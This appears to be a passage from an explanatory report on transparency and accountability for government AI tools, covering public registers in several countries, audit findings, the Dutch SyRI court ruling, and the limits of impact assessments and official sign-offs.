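A pilot can also become permanent without anyone announcing it. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. It also listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, although officials had been using it since June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found both errors by comparing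 the department's January inventory with a corrected one, which the department did not publish until July.

The agency itself can find out much sooner from its usage logs, which show what each role opened, when, and what happened to the claim next. Suppose a routine software update makes the words "in review" visible on every claimant's page. The hardship team, which decides on emergency payments, isn't supposed to know who is in the review queue. The analyst counts how often the team's officials open a claimant's page before deciding.

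| Month after launch | Hardship requests | Review status opened first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 3 | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| 6 | 500 | 230 | 46% |

No manager ordered this, and most of the officials probably think they are being thorough. But officials who decide whether someone can buy food this week can now see a flag that is wrong four times out of five. The analyst compares how often the team refuses requests from flagged and unflagged claimants, before and after the update. The director hides the status again without waiting for the result, because the record already excludes this use.

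Officials can put even a statistical analysis to a new use. Kupor gives the example of an analysis of past hiring that involves no decision about any individual. If officials later use its results to make a decision about an identifiable person, that is a separate use and needs its own assessment.

Logs don't show when a reviewer tells a colleague by phone that a claimant is in the queue, or when two people look at a screen together. They also contain data about employees, which a manager could use to judge how diligent they are. The analyst therefore reports by team and names individuals only if there is evidence of a breach.

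### Whether the signature means anything

An official who signs thirty documents a week can sign another without reading it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that the Homeland Security inventory looked as if several people had checked the entries differently and all signed off. In one case, the border agency reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. The invented agency forbids such deletions. When it reopens a record, it adds a new version and keeps the old ones.

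Direct evidence on whether signing makes officials more careful about AI is lacking, and the closest comparison comes from accounting. In 2009 the UK began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in their own name. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found that audit quality improved afterwards and that audits became more expensive. From 2017 the United States required audit firms to disclose the partner's name in a separate filing, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no consistent change in quality. Neither result transfers easily to a benefits agency, because auditors have clients, liability and a professional reputation at stake, but they are a reason not to expect much from requiring officials to sign.

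Asking questions early may do more than requiring a signature at the end. Kim and colleagues also examined a private company's tool for labelling documents. Managers had pushed for it to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible, and the team built something its users hadn't asked for. The company never deployed it. A careful official might have refused to sign at the end, but only after the money had been spent. The researchers recommend outside scrutiny while a project is still an idea, though they warn that organisations may treat this as a formality too. They tested their approach on only two systems, both in hindsight, and one of the six experts they consulted couldn't imagine an organisation volunteering for such scrutiny.

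The agency borrows a test from Kupor, who asks what supplied the justification for a decision. If an official's written reasons merely repeat the AI's output, that output was the basis for the decision, whoever approved it. By the same reasoning, the project team has accepted the risk if the director's reasons for accepting it merely repeat the team's summary. So the director writes the sign-off personally, after explaining the model to the statistician for half an hour without the developers in the room. The statistician asks how many people will go through a needless review, which groups nobody has tested, and what the staff will do on the morning after a suspension. If the director can't answer, the agency postpones the launch.

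## What published records contain and whether they change decisions

The invented agency's claimants, like most journalists and members of parliament, can read only what the agency publishes, usually a single entry in a government register. The claimants never see the director's sign-off or the assumptions log.

### Four countries' registers

The UK's repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, gives a one-line description of each tool. It lists DWP's model for Universal Credit advances alongside a mortgage repayment calculator and a chatbot that answers tax officials' questions about security policy. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many of the riskier tools are on it.

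The repository held only seven records in March 2024, according to Computer Weekly. It held 33 by January 2025, progress that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee criticised as slow in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives a count of 59 in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, gives 125 by April 2026. In an independent count, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* had collected 136 records from 73 public bodies by August 2026.

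The Dutch algorithm register passed 1,000 entries in 2025, many of them from municipalities. Canada publishes its impact assessments on the government's open data portal, and in November 2025 it added a separate register of about 400 AI systems. American agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventories.

These totals don't show which government is most open, because an American inventory can include ordinary office-assistant software, while a Canadian impact assessment covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions.

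### What the registers leave out

Nobody knows how many tools the UK's repository should contain. Ian Murray, a minister in the technology department, told Parliament in February 2026 that there is no single mandatory process for counting every AI tool in use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools in scope that they had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service, which runs the repository, says that it now has "a full picture" of central government. This does not cover tools that a department overlooked or started using later, or arm's-length bodies such as executive agencies, many of which deal with the public every day.

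The best measurement of how many AI systems go unregistered comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were developing, and they named 433. Only about 5% of these, or roughly 22, were in the public register. Some of the others were experiments that may not have needed an entry, but these are unlikely to account for all the unregistered systems.

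Outsiders have found similar gaps in official records by compiling their own lists. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) listed 55 British government tools by October 2023, and the official repository did not reach seven until five months later. In Canada, Joanna Redden and colleagues published a list of about 300 government uses of such tools in 2024, when the official portal held fewer than 20 impact assessments, though not every use on their list needed one.

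An auditor could use two such lists to estimate how many tools are missing. Suppose the auditor searches contracts and budgets, finds 50 tools in scope, and sees that 30 of them are among the repository's 136 records:

share published = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

estimated total = 136 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 227

missing = 227 − 136 ≈ 91

This estimate works only if the tools in the contracts are no more likely than others to have a published record. Large, well-known systems probably appear in both the contracts and the published records, so the true number missing would be higher than 91. The figures of 50 and 30 are invented, but departments could produce the real ones in a few weeks.

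A missing entry is also ambiguous, because the body may have no tools or may not have published its records. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The British government avoids part of this problem by requiring departments with no tools in scope to submit a nil return, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

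Campaigners blamed the early gaps on the standard's non-statutory status, which Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) argued had kept it from achieving its aims. The repository has since grown about nineteenfold without a statute, so a government policy can achieve a good deal when officials actively pursue it. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* quotes Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of the rollout, as saying that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit records. Her team had to help departments find their own tools.

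Murray told Parliament that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool in scope, but the policy is less strict than that. According to the government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only spending requests with certain risk or assurance ratings have to address this commitment. A team that answers "no" has to explain why it can't comply, but isn't automatically refused.

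### Two tiers of detail

A record under Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* has two tiers. The first is for the general public and describes in a few sentences what the tool does and why the body uses it. The second contains the details, and the government expects journalists, campaigners and other public bodies to read it. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

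This division matches what members of the public asked for in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study carried out while the government was designing the standard. Participants wanted as much information as possible to be available, but expected experts to examine it for them and raise any concerns. The second tier therefore matters more than its small readership suggests. If a department removes the error rates from it, experts cannot check them on the public's behalf.

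An official decides what to withhold by imagining a freedom of information request for the full internal record. If the department would release the whole record, it publishes it all. If it would black out some passages, it removes them or describes them more generally. It publishes nothing only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists.

The UK government gives two examples of how to mark a withheld field. The first is just the words "EXEMPT: National security". In the second, the department explains that details of the datasets could help hostile actors evade the tool, says that it has weighed the public interest, and cites the section of the Act. Only the second gives readers reasoning they can dispute, so it is a pity that the government also offers the first as an example to follow.

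### Gaming, security and trade secrets

Agencies most often defend secrecy by arguing that people will game the system. For example, if claimants learn that a sudden change of bank account raises the score, a fraudster will keep the old account. This argument is sound for some inputs and thresholds but weak for most other information in a record. Knowing that 80% of flags are wrong, or that the model wrongly flags one group more often than another, does not help anyone avoid a flag. The British standard similarly advises caution about technical design and data but says information on the tool's role in the decision may still be safe to release.

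Secrecy can also keep people from challenging a bad input. Few people can change their nationality to avoid a check, but the Dutch tax administration could still have argued that publishing its use of nationality would help fraudsters.

Attackers can use a published list of software components or an administrator's name. The standard suggests giving a team email address instead of a named person's. It adds that obscurity is a weak defence, and that a tool that becomes vulnerable when its owner completes the form probably has problems already. That reasoning is fair for a form this general, but it wouldn't justify publishing network diagrams.

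Suppliers may object that a record reveals their trade secrets. The standard calls for only general information and recommends that officials go through the questions with a reluctant supplier. It is best to do this early, because a supplier that learned of the requirement in the tender can't easily claim after winning the contract that it was unexpected.

The invented agency goes through its record line by line and asks whether each fact would help an overpaid claimant avoid a flag.

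| Information | Published? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and excluded uses | In full | Claimants need them to recognise a misuse |
| Precision, needless reviews and missed overpayments | In full | They don't help anyone avoid a flag |
| False positive rates by group | In full, with group sizes | The same |
| Inputs | By type, such as earnings and household | Exact fields could show what to hide |
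| Night on which the model scores a claim | Withheld | A claimant could delay reporting a change until afterwards |
| Weights and threshold | Withheld | Someone could test false answers against them |
| Supplier's past failures | Own limit on missing wage data only | The agency read the list in confidence |

The courts, the auditor and the data protection regulator can still see the lines withheld from publication. In a Dutch case, the state lost largely because it had not given the court enough information to check its system.

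### The risk model that a court could not check

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A 2014 law let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, debts and benefits. Municipalities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones.

It worked in four steps:

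1. Several public bodies agreed on a project and asked the social affairs minister to apply SyRI to an area.
2. A separate organisation combined their files, replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model.
3. It restored the names of the people who matched and passed their data to the ministry's inspectorate.
4. The inspectorate analysed the matches and produced risk reports, which could lead to an investigation.

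The law did not require anyone to tell residents that the system had processed their data. A coalition of civil rights groups, the trade union federation FNV and two writers sued the state.

The coalition described SyRI as large-scale data mining that could learn new patterns on its own, while the state said that it only compared existing files with fixed indicators. But the state wouldn't disclose the model or the indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour.

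On 5 February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it could not determine which description of SyRI was correct, because the state had not given it objectively verifiable information. The law also gave no information about how the risk model was validated. The judges were concerned that the system might link poverty or migrant background with fraud without anyone noticing, and they could not rule this out. The government did not appeal.

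The court found that SyRI's safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion, partly because no outsider could check the model. It did not find that SyRI discriminated or that its predictions were poor. The judgment also does not require agencies to publish every indicator. An agency with good reasons for secrecy still needs someone independent to examine the model and report on it, and a record complete enough for that person to use.

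### What auditors and researchers found

Other auditors and researchers have examined how good the documentation is, using quite different methods.

| Who and when | What they examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | Nine algorithms, against a set of basic requirements | Three met all of them |
| US Government Accountability Office, 2023 | Inventories from 20 agencies, with about 1,200 uses | Five were comprehensive; 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data |
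| UK National Audit Office, 2024 | Survey answers from 32 bodies on the transparency standard | Eight said they always or usually complied |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024 | AI systems reported by 70 organisations | No risk assessment for more than half of the systems in use |
| EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025 | Interviews with developers, users and experts | Attention to data protection, much less to other rights |

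The Dutch audit of 2022 is the most informative because the auditors examined the algorithms and their management as well as the paperwork. Six of the nine systems fell short, with problems such as poor control over performance, possible bias and unauthorised access. Nine systems are too few to estimate a national rate. The British figure is self-reported, so an organisation that interprets "usually" loosely could count itself as compliant.

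The EU agency's interviews, published in December 2025 as *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many interviewees knew how to carry out a data protection assessment but had no systematic way to consider other rights, such as the right to social assistance. They also relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. The interviews can't show how common these habits are, but they suggest that a longer form won't help if the people completing it don't know what the rights mean in practice.

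Developers' documents had similar gaps before most of these rules existed. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers had completed the training section in about 74% of the cards, the limitations section in 17% and the evaluation section in 15%. Many of these developers were hobbyists or researchers with no legal duty to document anything, and the data are several years old. But the pattern makes sense, because people write far more readily about what they built than about where it fails.

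The parts most often missing or vague in public bodies' records are the risks, the results for particular groups, the reasons for choosing a measure, and what the human reviewer actually does. In the entry for its advances model, DWP concludes that concerns about unfair treatment are "minimal". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says that one system for detecting fraud in claims for advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. DWP may dispute the word "discriminated", but someone who read only the public entry wouldn't know about the allegation.

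### Whether the public understands and trusts more

BritainThinks expected publication to raise public understanding and trust only slightly, if at all, because few people would engage with the subject. It based this judgement on discussions with participants before the repository existed.

The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase understanding and trust. It describes analysing published records and mentions "insights" for future policy, but gives no results. Analysing the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but to find out whether they change anyone's trust, the researchers would have to ask people, ideally after showing a record to only some of them.

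More trust isn't always a good result. A claimant who reads that four out of five flags are wrong may well trust the agency less, but the record will still have served its purpose. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data, quoted by the Open Government Partnership, thinks records alone can't earn trust and governments also need to ask communities what limits they want.

### Whether developers and officials act differently

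The clearest experiment concerns datasets and is reported in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they used it. Eleven also received a datasheet, a document describing the data's origin and contents. Those eleven raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and measured what people said during a single task, not what they would do at work with a manager and a deadline.

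As a test, Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads then tended to rise. Better documentation seems to make a model more attractive, which is useful for developers, but a rise in downloads doesn't show that people used the models more carefully.

Evidence about public officials comes mostly from case studies. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared two American departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to carry out a privacy impact assessment. The State Department paid little attention to privacy until the public objected. The Department of Homeland Security did far more, which the researchers attribute largely to its privacy office, whose experts had real standing inside the department. Homeland Security later abandoned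 its chips, but tests had also revealed technical failures, so the decision can't be attributed to the assessment alone.

In Britain, an ethics committee reviewed a West Midlands police project that tried to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 the developers reported a coding error, and the model's accuracy fell sharply after they corrected it. The committee advised against continuing the project in that form, and the police never put the model into use. The developers found the error, but the committee had the published results and made the problem hard to ignore.

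Several other changes came later than they should have. Rotterdam had used its welfare risk model for years before suspending it in 2021, after criticism from the city's own court of audit. Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check because of pilot results, not because of its earlier assessments. DWP told MPs that its advances model "did not work very well at first" and, as Public Law Project reports, promised to test new models on a small group before rolling them out more widely.

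| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets help engineers notice problems | Experiment with 23 people | Measured in one session |
| Better model cards increase use | Downloads of 42 models | Measured, but not for decisions about people |
| Public records raise trust | BritainThinks; Government Digital Service | Expected or announced, no published measurement |
| Assessments change public projects | A few case histories | Documented, with other causes possible |
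| DWP now tests models on small groups first | DWP's promise to MPs | Reported only |

Nobody seems to have measured whether a good record leads to fewer wrong decisions, which is the effect that matters most to claimants. A government that introduces a record in stages could measure this quite cheaply by choosing at random which offices start this year and which start next year. It could then compare how many projects each group changes or drops and how often claimants win their appeals.

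Published British records can't show whether completing a record has led a team to abandon a bad idea before piloting it. The standard encourages teams to complete a record during design, but the government doesn't publish records of tools that never reach a pilot. The lack of such cases in the repository is therefore not evidence that there were none.

### Do assessments only legitimise decisions already taken?

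Some critics think records can do harm. Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019) that companies often respond to privacy law with symbols of compliance, such as assessments and policies, which regulators and courts then accept as evidence of actual compliance. He built on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how employers responded to discrimination law.

This could happen in a public body without anyone lying. Suppose a minister announces the savings, the department signs the contract, and a junior official receives the form three weeks before launch. The official can't cancel the contract, so the only useful answer is that the safeguards are adequate. When a claimant complains two years later, the department replies that it carried out a full assessment. Australia's government used the Ombudsman's favourable report on Robodebt in a similar way.

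According to Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust Commons committee warns*, DWP planned to roll out a fraud model that could stop payments before they were made, although it had published no analysis of the effects on equality. This gave critics some reason to suspect that the department had made its plan before doing the analysis. An analysis that appears after such a plan isn't necessarily dishonest, but the people writing it know which conclusion would suit the department.

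Defenders of written justifications can point out that they also help people who challenge the public body. South Wales Police's own data protection assessment helped Edward Bridges in court because it gave his lawyers more to attack.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst expects organisations to shape assessments to suit their own interests. He gives assessments two purposes. The first is to make developers consider harm early, and the second is to document their choices and tests so that lawmakers can learn what is feasible and write better rules. Even a half-hearted assessment can serve the second purpose if people outside the organisation can read it.

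Both replies depend on people having access to an honest record, so neither helps much if the record is vague or secret. The criticism is strongest where the person who completes the assessment has no power to stop the project. Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison supports this, since both departments were subject to the same law but their privacy staff differed in standing. Abolishing the assessment would leave officials who can't stop a project with even less influence. It seems better to require the assessment before the contract is signed and to give someone the power to refuse the project.

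A public body could also publish yearly totals of how many assessments ended in approval, a change or a refusal. If an agency has completed 60 assessments and none led to a change or refusal, either its project teams are exceptionally good or the assessments are a formality. Yearly totals would not single out any team, whereas naming every abandoned idea might discourage teams from proposing any.

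### Signs of a weak record

A reader without access to the model can still learn a lot from the record. These signs come from the cases and studies above and from earlier failures:

1. The risk field contains a conclusion but no risks.
2. The figures, such as overall accuracy, don't reveal how many people the tool wrongly affects.
3. Human review is the only safeguard, with no evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.
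4. Withheld fields give no specific reason, or they all give the same one.
5. The dates don't fit. The record may be newer than the tool, or the tool may still be called a pilot two years after launch.
6. The authors describe the software in detail but not what an official may do with the result.
7. Nothing was rejected. There is no discarded alternative, no disagreement and no feature that the team changed because of the assessment.
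8. No result would count as failure, because the record contains no limit or stop condition.

One sign alone may have an innocent explanation. A simple tool may need only a one-page record, and security can justify an empty field. A reader who finds four or five signs has good reason to request the internal record and ask who had the power to refuse deployment.

The invented agency's communications office drafts a public entry that reads, "Our model is highly accurate, robust safeguards are in place, and a human always makes the final decision." The draft shows at least five of the eight signs. The director replaces it with the page signed on 12 January, which includes the estimate of 120 false debts a year.
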